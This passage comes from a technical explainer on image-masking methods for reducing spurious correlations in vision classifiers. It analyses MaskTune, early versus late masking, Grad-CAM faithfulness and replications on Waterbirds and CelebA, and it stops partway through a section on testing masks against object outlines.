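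The product $QK^\top$ contains a score for every pair of tokens, $D$ is the number of entries in each vector being compared, and $V$ holds the information the tokens pass on. The softmax exponentiates the scores and scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a visible token has a score of 1 for each of two visible tokens and 3 for a hidden one. Without the mask, the weights are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so the hidden token gets most of the weight. With the mask, the third score becomes minus infinity, its exponential is zero, and the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

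This blocks leakage completely because attention is the only place where tokens exchange information. All other operations in a ViT treat each token separately. The mask has to apply in every layer, and the classifier at the end must not read the hidden tokens either. (Taken literally, the formula leaves a hidden token without any valid weights, since its whole row is minus infinity, so code has to delete such tokens or ignore their output.)

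Dropping tokens makes a transformer insensitive to the mask's colour. Balasubramanian and Feizi write that it also makes the transformer insensitive to the mask's shape, but the remaining tokens keep their position encodings, so the network could in principle still infer where the gap is.

### Early and late masking

All of the methods so far apply the mask from the input onwards, which is called *early masking*. *Late masking* runs the network on the whole image and multiplies only the final feature map by the mask:

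$$\text{early: } y=g(h(x\odot m))\qquad\text{late: } y=g(h(x)\odot m')$$

Here $h$ is the backbone, $g$ the classification head, $m$ the mask, and $m'$ the same mask at the feature map's resolution. Late masking is convenient because it needs no fill. It also seems reasonable, since each cell of the feature map corresponds to a place in the image.

Comparing early and late masking is only informative if both use the same good mask, since a bad mask could otherwise cause any difference. An *oracle mask*, made from human outlines of the object, meets this requirement. With oracle masks of the birds, Aniraj and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 97.2% for early masking and 84.0% for late masking. They report 95.8% for the same network fine-tuned without a mask, so late masking appears to have done worse than no masking.

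For Waterbird200, the accuracies are 88.8% and 74.8%. They come from the group's earlier study of masking strategies, in which Aniraj and colleagues trained a segmentation network on the human outlines and used its predicted masks. These overlapped well with the true ones, with a Dice score (100 is a perfect match) of about 92 for the birds on the new backgrounds. The full results on Waterbird200 are more varied than the headline pair:

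| Network | Layers trained | No mask | Late mask | Early mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-B | Last only | 66.0% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | All | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B | Last only | 76.6% | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| ViT-B | All | 68.4% | 74.8% | 88.8% |

The gap comes from the *receptive field*, the part of the image that can influence a given cell. A 3×3 convolution reaches one cell in each direction, two in a row reach two cells, and so on. By the last layer, a cell on a bird's wing also contains information about the water around it. In a ViT, a token can draw on the whole image from the first attention layer on. A late mask that keeps the wing's cell also keeps the information about the water.

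Training can make this worse, because if the background helps to predict the species, the backbone can lower the loss by moving background information into the cells that the mask keeps. This would explain why the late mask works nearly as well as the early one on a frozen ConvNeXt, while training all layers adds seven points with the early mask and almost nothing with the late one. Moving the mask one stage earlier in ConvNeXt-S raised accuracy from 77.2% to 81.2%, and moving the mask to the input raised accuracy to 88.0%.

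The size of the gap also depends on which tokens the classifier uses. The ViT results above use the average of the patch tokens and the class token, an extra token that gathers information from the whole image. With the patch tokens alone and all layers trained, late masking reached 84.5% and early masking 89.2%, so the gap shrank from 14 points to under 5. With the patch tokens alone and a frozen backbone, late masking did better than early masking, at 71.6% to 66.4%.

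### Masks in training only, or also at test time

Aniraj and colleagues also tried every combination of masked and unmasked images in training and testing. These are accuracies on Waterbird200 with early masks and only the last layer trained:

| Training images | Test images | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmasked | Unmasked | 66.0% | 76.6% |
| Unmasked | Masked | 68.5% | 83.0% |
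| Masked | Unmasked | 67.2% | 82.2% |
| Masked | Masked | 80.1% | 86.9% |

Masking only at test time helps ConvNeXt-B little, and on the original CUB photographs it lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 77.5%. ViT-B lost only 1.5 points on the same photographs, so the unfamiliar fill probably explains most of ConvNeXt-B's loss. A classifier that will see masked images at test time should therefore train on images masked with the same fill.

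Masking images only during training saves computation at test time, because the deployed classifier takes an ordinary image and needs no mask. MaskTune and Hide-and-Seek both work this way. But the classifier trains on partial images and then has to handle full ones, including the background. If it never sees a lake in training, it doesn't learn to ignore lakes, and ConvNeXt-B gained only 1.2 points from training-only masking. Hide-and-Seek avoids part of this problem because it hides different patches in every epoch, so the network still trains on every part of the image, whereas a fixed saliency mask hides the same region every time. With Hide-and-Seek, ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.2%.

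Masking test images as well as training images gives the best results when the masks are good, but the test masks have to be made without the true label. Grad-CAM can produce a mask from the predicted class, which requires a forward and a backward pass through the first classifier, then a forward pass through the second. The elbow rule cannot be used in its published form because it needs the loss on the true label. The classifier also cannot recover from a bad mask at test time. If a hide-mask covers the bird in a test image, only the background is left to classify, whereas the bird stays visible if masks are applied only in training.

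If the Grad-CAM mask is fixed, it is safer to apply it only during training. Masking at test time makes sense when the mask comes from a more dependable source, such as a segmentation network, which needs outlines to train on, or a selector trained jointly with the classifier. The two-stage transformer of Aniraj and colleagues uses a jointly trained selector. They estimate that the model needs 22.8 billion operations per image if the selector keeps 30% of the tokens for the second pass, compared with 17.5 billion for a standard ViT-B.

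## Retraining with the most salient region hidden: MaskTune

Several other papers on spurious correlations use MaskTune as a baseline. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier with ERM until it fits the training data.
2. Compute an XGradCAM map of the predicted class for every training image.
3. Set the pixels to zero wherever the map is more than two standard deviations above its mean. The label stays the same.
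4. Starting from the weights of the ERM model, train on the masked images for one epoch, at the small learning rate with which ERM training ended.

In the MaskTune experiment on handwritten digits, the learning rate started at 0.01 and halved every 25 epochs for 100 epochs, so the last rate was 0.00125. The extra steps take little time. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues timed everything after ERM training on Waterbirds at 6.5 minutes, compared with 58 minutes for *Just Train Twice* (JTT), a method that retrains with extra weight on the images that a first model got wrong.

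### Why only one epoch, at a small rate

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that larger learning rates or more epochs made the network forget the useful features it had learned with ERM. Those features still matter because the test images are unmasked and the masked region may well have been good evidence.

To see what the fine-tuning can do, suppose a toy classifier adds up two weighted cues, the bird and the background, each +1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird". ERM has given the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 3. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the classifier gets it wrong. A waterbird on water scores 1 + 3 = 4. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient on the bird's weight is then only 0.018, so training hardly changes that weight any more.

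Hiding the water sets the background cue to 0. The same image then scores 1, and the gradient on the bird's weight rises to 0.27, about fifteen times its value with the water visible. If fine-tuning raises that weight to 4, the waterbird on land scores 4 − 3 = +1 and is classified correctly.

The background's weight is still 3, because a cue that is always zero gets no gradient. So in this toy case MaskTune keeps the shortcut and adds other evidence, which has to outweigh it. If the bird's weight reached only 2.5, the model would still misclassify the waterbird on land. In a deep network, many features share weights, so long fine-tuning can overwrite features learned earlier, including useful ones. The length of fine-tuning is therefore a compromise between adding too little new evidence and forgetting too much.

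### What the proposition proves

The MaskTune paper backs the method with a short proposition. Let $C(m)$ be some measure of how complex a model $m$ is, and assume that training always returns the least complex model with zero training loss. If the ERM model and the fine-tuned model both fit the training data, then

$$C(m_{\text{final}})\ \ge\ C(m_{\text{initial}})$$

The fine-tuned model can't be simpler than the original model, because it was already a candidate when ERM training returned the original.

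This is correct, but it doesn't show whether the new features are the right ones. Suppose that recognising water has a complexity of 2 and recognising the bird 5. ERM learns to use the water, the mask hides it, and the fine-tuned model uses the bird. If the birds were very distinctive and the scenery varied, the numbers might be reversed, and masking would then move the model from the bird to the scenery. The inequality is 5 ≥ 2 in both cases. It would also hold for masks that are placed at random or hide nothing, since it allows the two complexities to be equal.

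The proof also assumes that the fine-tuned model has zero loss on the original images. MaskTune instead fine-tunes the model on the masked images, for a single epoch, so the evidence for MaskTune has to come from experiments.

### Digits with a blue square

The cleanest test uses MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to separate the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. In the training images, they put a small blue square in the top left corner of 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high ones. One test set had no squares. The other, biased set had squares on all the high digits and none of the low ones, so a network that used only the square would misclassify every image.

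MaskTune reached 98.3% on the biased set and 98.5% on the plain one. In a control experiment with randomly placed masks, from 2×2 pixels up to half the width of the image, the network got 59.1% on the biased set, with a standard deviation of 9 points over repeated runs, and 91.0% on the plain set. This is good evidence that the gain comes from where the mask is placed rather than from training on damaged images in general.

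But the test is nearly ideal for the method. The cue is small and never touches the digit, and a black mask is invisible against the black background.

With two coloured patches instead of one, a single round of MaskTune got only 24.7% on the biased set. Presumably the mask covered one patch and the network switched to the other. Repeating the procedure helped a great deal, provided that each round kept the masks of the earlier rounds:

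| Rounds of masking | Biased set, masks kept | Biased set, only the newest mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24.7% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 24.9% |

(The two figures for one round come from the same procedure, so they differ only by noise.) If each new mask replaces the previous one, hiding the second patch uncovers the first.

Nobody knows how many cues a real dataset contains. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest stopping when the network can no longer fit the masked training images because no useful features remain. By then, however, the last mask must have removed the task-relevant evidence too, so one would need to go back at least one round. They used a single round in their other experiments to save time.

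According to the MaskTune paper, the method may also be unable to handle cues that slightly change every pixel, such as the almost imperceptible tint that some cameras and medical devices add. The tint covers the whole image, so there is no particular region to hide.

### CelebA and ImageNet-9

On CelebA hair colour, the paper reports worst-group accuracy of 78.0% for MaskTune and 47.2% for ERM. Average accuracy was 91.3% for MaskTune and 95.6% for ERM. The paper's example maps show the ERM model using the face and the fine-tuned model using more of the hair.

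The size of the gain is uncertain because the ERM figure apparently doesn't come from a matched run. The paper credits that figure to Sagawa and colleagues, who measured 41.1%.

MaskTune's 78.0% is more interesting when compared with the results of other methods that don't use group labels. The best of these, DivDis, got 55.0%. JTT gets 81.1% when its settings are chosen using a validation set with group labels, but only 40.6% without one. If MaskTune's result holds up, the method removes the need to know the spurious feature in advance.

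The results on ImageNet-9 are much smaller:

| Test set | ERM | MaskTune |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Mixed-Same | 89.8% | 91.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | 75.6% | 78.6% |
| Foreground only | 85.6% | 88.1% |

The background gap (Mixed-Same minus Mixed-Rand) falls from 14.2 to 12.5 points, so most of the dependence on the background remains. Two other methods in the comparison, CIM and a counterfactual generative network, scored 81.1% and 80.1% on Mixed-Rand. The ERM column comes from Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, while Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues started from a network pretrained on all of ImageNet. Such networks tend to have smaller gaps anyway, so I wouldn't give much weight to a difference of 1.7 points.

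They also ran MaskTune on the full ImageNet to see whether it does harm when nobody knows of a spurious feature. Accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 78.2%. Some classes improved a lot, such as "projectile, missile", which rose from 25% to 80%. Since the average fell, the other classes together must have lost more than these gained. ImageNet also has a separate class called "missile", so part of that jump may just come from the model switching images from one label to the other.

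### The corrected Waterbirds

The Waterbirds result in the MaskTune paper does not come from the usual dataset. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found two faults in it and corrected both:

- Some of the background photographs already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. They removed these images by hand.
- Some landbird species had the label "waterbird", because the names of the species are similar. They relabelled them.

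Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues distribute the corrected images with their code.

On the corrected data, the results over several runs were:

| Method | Worst group | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 80.8% ± 1.3 | 94.0% |
| MaskTune | 86.4% ± 1.9 | 93.0% |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 89.3% ± 3.1 | 94.4% |

So masking added 5.6 points. The gap between the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues measured for ERM and the 80.8% reached here without masking is almost four times as large.

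That gain may not be due to the cleaning alone, since the two ERM models come from different groups and were trained with different settings. Other ERM results on the original images include 62.6%, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), and 70.8%, from Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues. Compared with the higher figure, the corrections add 10 points, which is still more than the masking adds.

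The faults hurt ERM in particular, plausibly because a landbird labelled "waterbird" and pasted onto a forest belongs to the smallest group, and both the bird and the background suggest "landbird", which counts as wrong. High accuracy is still possible because the mislabelling follows species, so a network can learn that a certain songbird counts as a waterbird. Well-tuned group DRO reaches about 91% on the original images.

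Scores on the two versions of Waterbirds shouldn't be compared directly, but *Decompose-and-Compose* seems to mix them in its comparison table. It lists MaskTune at 86.4% ± 1.9 in the worst group and 93.0% ± 0.7 on average, beside a worst-group ERM baseline of 70.8%. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues mark the MaskTune row as their own reproduction, but all four numbers match the MaskTune paper exactly and were most likely copied from it. The table makes MaskTune appear to improve worst-group accuracy by almost 16 points.

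### Abstaining when the two models disagree

MaskTune leaves one with two models, the ERM model and the fine-tuned one, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also use the pair for *selective classification*, where a classifier may decline to answer. They multiply the probabilities that the two models give to a class and answer only if the product is above a threshold $\gamma$:

$$P_{\text{initial}}\cdot P_{\text{final}} > \gamma$$

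They set $\gamma$ on validation images so that the classifier answers, say, 90% of the time. With $\gamma=0.5$, the classifier answers if the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, since their product is about 0.86. If the second probability is 0.30, the product is about 0.29 and the classifier gives no answer.

A second proposition explains the idea for linear regression with at least as many features as training examples. One model uses a cue $s$ and the other features $z$, the other model uses $z$ alone, and each is the solution with the smallest weights that fits the data. Subtracting the paper's two solutions gives the difference between their predictions on a new example:

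$$f_{\text{initial}}-f_{\text{final}}=\hat w\,(s-\beta^\top z)$$

Here $\hat w$ is the weight of the cue, and $\beta^\top z$ is the cue's value predicted from the other features, based on the training data. The models agree exactly when the cue has this predicted value. If all training cows stand on grass, the models disagree on a cow on a road, and the classifier can abstain.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, MaskTune had an error of 6.5% when it answered about 95% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the best earlier method. When answering 90% of the time, the earlier method was slightly better, at 4.67% against 4.74%. The experiments did not include a control that combined two ordinary ERM models, so some of the benefit may come from combining two networks.

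### Replications

The most useful independent test of MaskTune is in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024). They adapted MaskTune's code and ran it on the original Waterbirds dataset with a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the usual ResNet-50. Worst-group accuracy fell from 44.9% with standard training (ERM) to 35.7% with MaskTune, while average accuracy rose slightly, from 97.7% to 98.2%.

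The choice of threshold explains much of this. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried seven thresholds, from the mean of the map to three standard deviations above it, and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. They weighted that accuracy by the group sizes in the training data, because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced and even the unweighted average accuracy on it would reveal information about the groups.

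This procedure selected the mean as the threshold, which hides the largest area. Worst-group accuracy averaged 46.8% over all seven thresholds, so selecting by validation accuracy gave one of the worse ones. Based on the reported ratios, the best threshold would have reached about 54%, and the best ERM setting about 46%. So masking could help on the original Waterbirds too, but finding the right threshold would have required group labels, which undercuts the method's main attraction.

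Their networks did badly in general. Even group DRO got only 68.5%, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to how a well-tuned ResNet-50 would perform.

Both they and Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues also tested MaskTune on other datasets. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Tested by | ERM | MaskTune |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, class-balanced for MaskTune | Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues | 41.7% | 79.4% |
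| CelebA, 15% of the training images | Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | 34.8% | 37.0% |
| MetaShift | Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues | 61.3% | 66.3% |
| Dominoes | Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Coloured digits, odd or even | Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | 56.0% | 72.8% |
| Coloured digits, ten classes | Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | 47.0% | 13.9% |

One likely reason the two CelebA results differ so much is that Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues balanced the classes when they reproduced MaskTune. Blond men belong to the smaller class, so balancing alone should make the network predict "blond" more often and raise accuracy in that group. Without a balanced ERM baseline, it's unclear how much of the 38 points comes from the mask.

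Dominoes is the most surprising failure, because the ERM model does focus more on the spurious half, as MaskTune assumes. I suspect the mask is too small. The digit fills half of the image, and a threshold of two standard deviations can hide at most a fifth of the map, so enough of the digit may remain visible to identify it.

In the coloured digits, the spurious feature is the colour of the digit itself, so a mask that hides the colour also hides the shape. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the collapse with ten classes to this loss of relevant features. They found a smaller drop on the plain CUB photographs, which have no known spurious correlation, where average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 70.1%.

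*TExplain* (2023) reports a more favourable result for a vision transformer on Waterbirds, with 95.2% for MaskTune, 91.7% for random masks and 89.8% for ERM. But it shares authors with the MaskTune paper. The standard deviations are also large, at 5 points for MaskTune and 8 for ERM, so the differences may be noise.

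## Why a saliency mask can hide the evidence the task needs

A saliency map shows what a trained model used, but a mask for retraining has to separate what the task requires from what it doesn't. The table shows what happens on Waterbirds if the mask covers exactly the region the first model relied on, and the second model trains only on the masked images:

| First model relies on | Hide-mask | Keep-mask |
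| --- | --- | --- |
| The bird | Only the background stays visible, so the second model learns the background rule. | Only the bird stays visible, so the second model learns to recognise birds. |
| The background | Only the bird stays visible, so the second model learns to recognise birds. | Only the background stays visible, so the second model learns the background rule. |
| Both | Only the less salient remains of each stay visible, and the second model learns whichever predict the label better. | Both stay visible, so the second model can learn the same mixture again. |

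The result in the last row is unstable in practice. If the bird scores slightly higher than the water, a threshold between the two scores hides only the bird, which gives the same result as in the first row.

When a hide-mask covers the bird, the image keeps its original label, so a picture of a lake with the bird masked out is still labeled as a waterbird. The background matches the label in 95% of the training images. The classifier can learn only from the background and the outline of the mask, so predicting the label from the background is the best rule left.

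*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) shows how such a rule performs at test time. A trained Waterbirds model classified 1,000 test images with the foreground filled in. Its accuracy was 90.6% and 97.3% in the two groups where the background matches the bird, but 30.3% and 34.5% in the other two. With only the foreground visible, its worst-group accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 70.5% on the full input. The foreground came from the model's own segments, so parts of some birds may have survived in the background images. The model was not retrained on backgrounds, and doing so would presumably have widened the gap between the matching and mismatched groups.

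MaskTune starts from the ERM weights, so the damage is more gradual. Suppose this time that ERM has given the toy classifier from the last section a weight of 3 for the bird and 1 for the background. A waterbird on land scores 3 − 1 = 2, which is correct. With the bird hidden, a waterbird on water scores 1, so training raises the background's weight. The weight settles at ln 19 ≈ 2.94, where the classifier is 95% confident, because 5% of the images contradict the rule.

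The bird's weight gets no gradient and stays at 3. The waterbird on land now scores 3 − 2.94 = 0.06, which is barely correct. If the bird's weight had been 2, the classifier would get that image wrong. On the harsher version of Waterbirds, which has no exceptions, the background's weight would grow without limit and eventually exceed any bird weight.

### What ERM models attend to

The effect of a mask therefore depends on which row of the table applies. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues found more saliency on the bird than on the background in Waterbirds, but more on the spurious digit than on the vehicle in Dominoes. They sorted the training images into four groups by the ERM model's loss, then averaged the XGradCAM scores over the pixels of each part within each group. Both tendencies were stronger on images with a low loss. A hide-mask on Waterbirds is therefore most likely to cover the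 bird in the images with the lowest loss.

Their explanation is that ERM attends to whichever part makes the label easier to predict across the whole dataset. The strength of the correlation can't be the only factor, since the digit agrees with the label in 90% of their Dominoes images, less than the 95% for the background in Waterbirds. But telling a 0 from a 1 is much easier than telling a car from a truck. In Waterbirds, the birds may also have been easier to recognize because the network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds.

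They also trained their own method under both assumptions about the salient part. These are worst-group accuracies on validation images:

| Dataset | Salient part treated as task-relevant | Salient part treated as spurious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 88.4% | 22.6% |
| MetaShift | 79.0% | 45.0% |
| CelebA | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| Dominoes | 19.6% | 89.2% |

The method combines parts of images from different classes, so the wrong assumption gives birds the wrong labels. This mislabeling probably does more damage than hiding the bird would. Still, the results agree with the attention measurement on both datasets.

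The measurement is easy to overinterpret because it is an average per pixel. If a bird fills a fifth of the image and its pixels score twice as high as the rest, two thirds of the total saliency is still on the background. The average also reveals little about individual images. Grad-CAM pictures in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) show an ERM model with considerable attention on the background of Waterbirds images. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has gradient-based maps for ten randomly selected images, and ERM relied on the background in some of them but not others. In examples from *Corner Cases* (2025), a larger object made the model ignore the background. These are only pictures, but they suggest that images from one dataset can fall under different rows of the table.

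Larger-scale evidence from vision transformers is mixed. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* describes an ImageNet test that removes one token at a time, without Grad-CAM, and divides the largest effect of a token outside the object's bounding box by the largest effect of one inside. For a transformer trained with labels, this ratio averaged 0.64 on images that three models all classified correctly and 0.94 on images that at least one of them got wrong, which resembles the finding about low-loss images on Waterbirds. But for objects that covered more than 80 of the 196 tokens, the ratio was lower on the harder images, so the overall difference comes from smaller objects. A smaller object also leaves more tokens outside the box, which raises the outside maximum even without a shortcut.

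A different model can give the opposite result on the same dataset. In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, Zawish and Davy (2026) used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to compare image patches with a text such as "a photo of a bird". On Waterbirds, CLIP gave the background patches higher similarity scores than the bird patches. Keeping only the half of the patches most similar to the text lowered worst-group accuracy from 50.8% to 18.5%. Text similarity is not the same as Grad-CAM saliency, but here too a mask meant to keep the relevant patches can keep the wrong ones. A result for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds may therefore not hold for another model, so each model has to be checked.

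### Why MaskTune can still help on Waterbirds

On both Waterbirds and Dominoes, MaskTune's effect seems to be the opposite of what the attention measurement predicts. MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy by 5.6 points on the corrected Waterbirds dataset, although it should do harm there if ERM models attend to the bird. On Dominoes, worst-group accuracy fell by 7 points, even though the model attends to the spurious digit and the method should therefore work well.

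Partial masks could explain both results. On Dominoes, they may leave enough of the digit to recognise it. On Waterbirds, a mask that hides only a bird's head leaves the wings and tail visible, so the network has to rely on them more. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues similarly argue that once a mask hides a cow's head, the model can also learn the texture of its skin.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared thresholds. On the original Waterbirds, their largest masks lowered worst-group accuracy but slightly raised average accuracy, as one would expect if large masks hid the whole bird and pushed the model towards the background. Some of the smaller masks must have done better than ERM, since the average over all thresholds did.

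The selection procedure may have favoured the harmful masks, because it gave more weight to the common groups, where classifying by background works well. On the coloured digits and CelebA, the same procedure chose thresholds 2.5 or 3 standard deviations above the mean. This evidence fits the partial-mask explanation, but it is indirect, because the comparison did not measure how much of each bird the masks covered.

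Another possibility is that the masks cover the water only in the images where the model relied on it. The pictures above make this plausible, but the MaskTune paper doesn't break down the gain by what each mask covered, so this remains untested. Differences between first models may matter in the same way. In *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (2024), the original Waterbirds model had a worst-group accuracy of only 28.4%, so it must have relied heavily on the background. MaskTune raised this to 45.7%, a much larger gain than on the corrected dataset, though a model that starts so low also has more room to improve.

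Fine-tuning for only one short epoch can explain why masking does little damage, but not why it helps. If the background's weight in the toy classifier rises only from 1 to 1.5, the waterbird on land is still classified correctly, but its score falls from 2 to 1.5. The MaskTune paper gives no figures for longer fine-tuning, so it is hard to judge how much the short epoch matters.

Finally, some of the gain may come from training on damaged images of any kind. The random-mask results in the *TExplain* experiment suggest this but are too noisy to be sure, and the MaskTune paper includes a random-mask control only for the handwritten digits.

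Partial masking is the best explanation so far because it accounts for the results on both Waterbirds and Dominoes. If this is right, MaskTune works on Waterbirds because it hides part of the bird and makes the network use the rest, which is not the reason usually given.

### When the map is wrong about the model

So far the map has accurately shown what the model used. Grad-CAM doesn't guarantee this, because it gives each channel a single weight for all positions. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 at both the top and bottom of the image, but the later layers use only the top one. If the gradient is 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom, the average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by 0.5, so both positions get a score of 2 even though the bottom doesn't affect the output. XGradCAM gives the same scores here, since its weighted average is also 0.5.

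Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a general version of this for a small network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature map to zero and drew all other weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If the network has $V>20$ filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position, including the unused ones, is at least

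$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big]\ \ge\ \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

where $h\times w$ is the size of the activation maps before pooling, $h'\times w'$ their size after it, and $m$ the image patch that the filters see at that position. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, and it is higher for brighter patches.

With random weights, the weighted sum of the channels is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the map is positive on average where a correct map would have zeros. The theorem covers only untrained networks with this simple structure, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also ran an experiment on a trained network.

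They modified a VGG-16 so that its first dense layer could not read the bottom nine rows of the last convolutional layer's 14×14 grid. The cells above those rows still receive information from further down the image, so only the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot influence the output at all. The network still reached 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

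For the test, they made two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the unseen part. One set joined two photographs, and the other came from an image generator. They then divided the norm of the map in the unseen part (the square root of its summed squares) by the norm of the whole map:

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
| --- | --- | --- |
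| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGradCAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

A uniform map would score 49% on this measure, so Grad-CAM's error is moderate. HiResCAM avoids this error by multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead of an average gradient. However, its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although most of that area could affect the network's output.

The averaging problem affects networks that flatten the grid and pass it to dense layers, such as VGG. It doesn't arise in the usual Waterbirds experiments, which use a ResNet-50, because the gradients in that network's last convolutional layer are uniform within each channel.

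But a ResNet-50 map can still mislead, because a cell's position in a deep layer is a weak guide to where its information came from. Wang and Lu replaced the activations at the background's location in Waterbirds images. Beyond a median of 61% of the way through ResNet-50, the replacement no longer undid the background's effect. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, which comes after that point, so a high score on the bird's cells may partly reflect information about the water that has spread to them.

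The retraining results from Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues show that the salient pixels mostly belong to the bird, but not that the model relied on the bird alone. A mask that hides the saliency peak would cover the bird even if the model had inferred the label from the water.

### When the map covers only part of the object

Even an accurate map needn't cover the whole object. A network can often recognise a horse from its head, so it may not use the legs. This problem is familiar in *weakly supervised localisation*, which uses a network trained only on image labels to locate objects. *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization Using Adversarial Erasing and Pseudo Label* (2024) reports that class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, usually mark only the most discriminative part of an object.

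A common remedy is *adversarial erasing*, which removes the marked part and trains on what remains. In *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2018), one classifier finds the most discriminative region, and the method erases that region from the feature maps before a second classifier uses them. In one example with a horse, the second classifier highlighted the forelegs, and combining the two classifiers' maps covers more of the animal.

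Adversarial erasing is almost the same operation as the masking in MaskTune, but it makes the opposite assumption, that the salient region is part of the object and that more of the object is left. The localisation results support the partial-mask explanation of the Waterbirds gain, since they show that a network can learn new parts of an object after the most salient one is masked.

*Online Refinement of Low-level Feature Based Activation Map* (2021) warns that erasing everything above a threshold sometimes removes the whole object. The image then keeps its label but no longer contains the evidence for it, as in the first row of the table. The paper's own method erases only a random selection of the pixels that are both above a threshold and inside a rectangle around the peak, so part of the discriminative region always remains visible.

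*Find it if You Can* (2020) trains a localising network and a classifier against each other. The localiser is trained to mark so much of the image that the classifier fails once the marked area is removed. Marking the whole image would be a trivial solution, so the method penalises large maps. MaskTune has no such adversarial training, and only its threshold limits the size of the mask.

When the map covers only part of the object, a hide-mask leaves the rest visible, which can be useful. A keep-mask instead removes the parts the first model didn't use. If the map marks only the beak, the second model is trained without the wings and may fail on a test image where the beak is turned away.

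### When the object and the spurious cue overlap

The table is based on the assumption that a mask can separate the two kinds of evidence. On CelebA this is difficult even with a perfect outline of the hair, because some cues to gender are in the face, next to the hair, and other spurious cues are in the hair itself. In Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues' label counts, 46% of the blond people have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the others, and only 0.6% are bald or wear a hat, compared with 8%. So the amount and shape of visible hair partly predict its colour, and no mask can remove those cues while leaving the hair intact.

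This may be one reason why their choice of which part to treat as task-relevant made so little difference on CelebA (84.6% and 83.9%). They suggest that the ERM map misses some of the hair, so both the mask and its inverse contain enough hair to show its colour.

Zawish and Davy hid the background without retraining CLIP. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 50.8% to 66.5% but lowered it on CelebA from 79.6% to 65.2%, because the gender cue in CelebA was in the foreground and stayed visible. The segmentation was automatic, so the mask may also have removed some of the hair.

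Judging a model by its maps is also harder when the cues are this close together. *Attention IoU* (2025) scored how well Grad-CAM maps matched outlines of the relevant facial features. On Waterbirds, the score correlated strongly with worst-group accuracy, but on CelebA it did not. For example, the attribute "wearing lipstick" had a fairly high worst-group accuracy but a low score.

The overlap can even occur inside a single channel. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained a ResNet-50 to tell malignant from benign skin lesions. In their training data, 46% of the benign images contained a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant images did. Some channels responded only to the lesion and others mainly to the patch. A third type highlighted the lesion in images without a patch, but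 highlighted the patch when there was one.

If a channel of the third type dominated the map, a hide-mask could create a new shortcut. In benign images with a patch, it would cover the patch and leave the lesion visible. In all other images, including every malignant one, it would cover the lesion. The second model could then learn to classify any image with a visible lesion as benign, even though the map correctly showed what the channel responded to. Le and colleagues did not retrain on such masks, so this is only a prediction, but it follows from the behaviour they observed.

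## How to test whether a mask has removed task-relevant regions

A mask that hides the birds may not lower validation accuracy. If the validation images contain the same correlation as the training images, a second classifier that learned only the water is still right on about 95% of them. Five tests can detect the damage more directly. The first takes the least effort and requires no training, so it can reveal a bad mask before anyone trains another classifier.

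### Compare masks with outlines of the object

Take a small sample, say 25 images from each group, outline the object in each one by hand, and compare the outline with the mask. Three useful numbers describe the mask:

- the share of the object that the mask hides;
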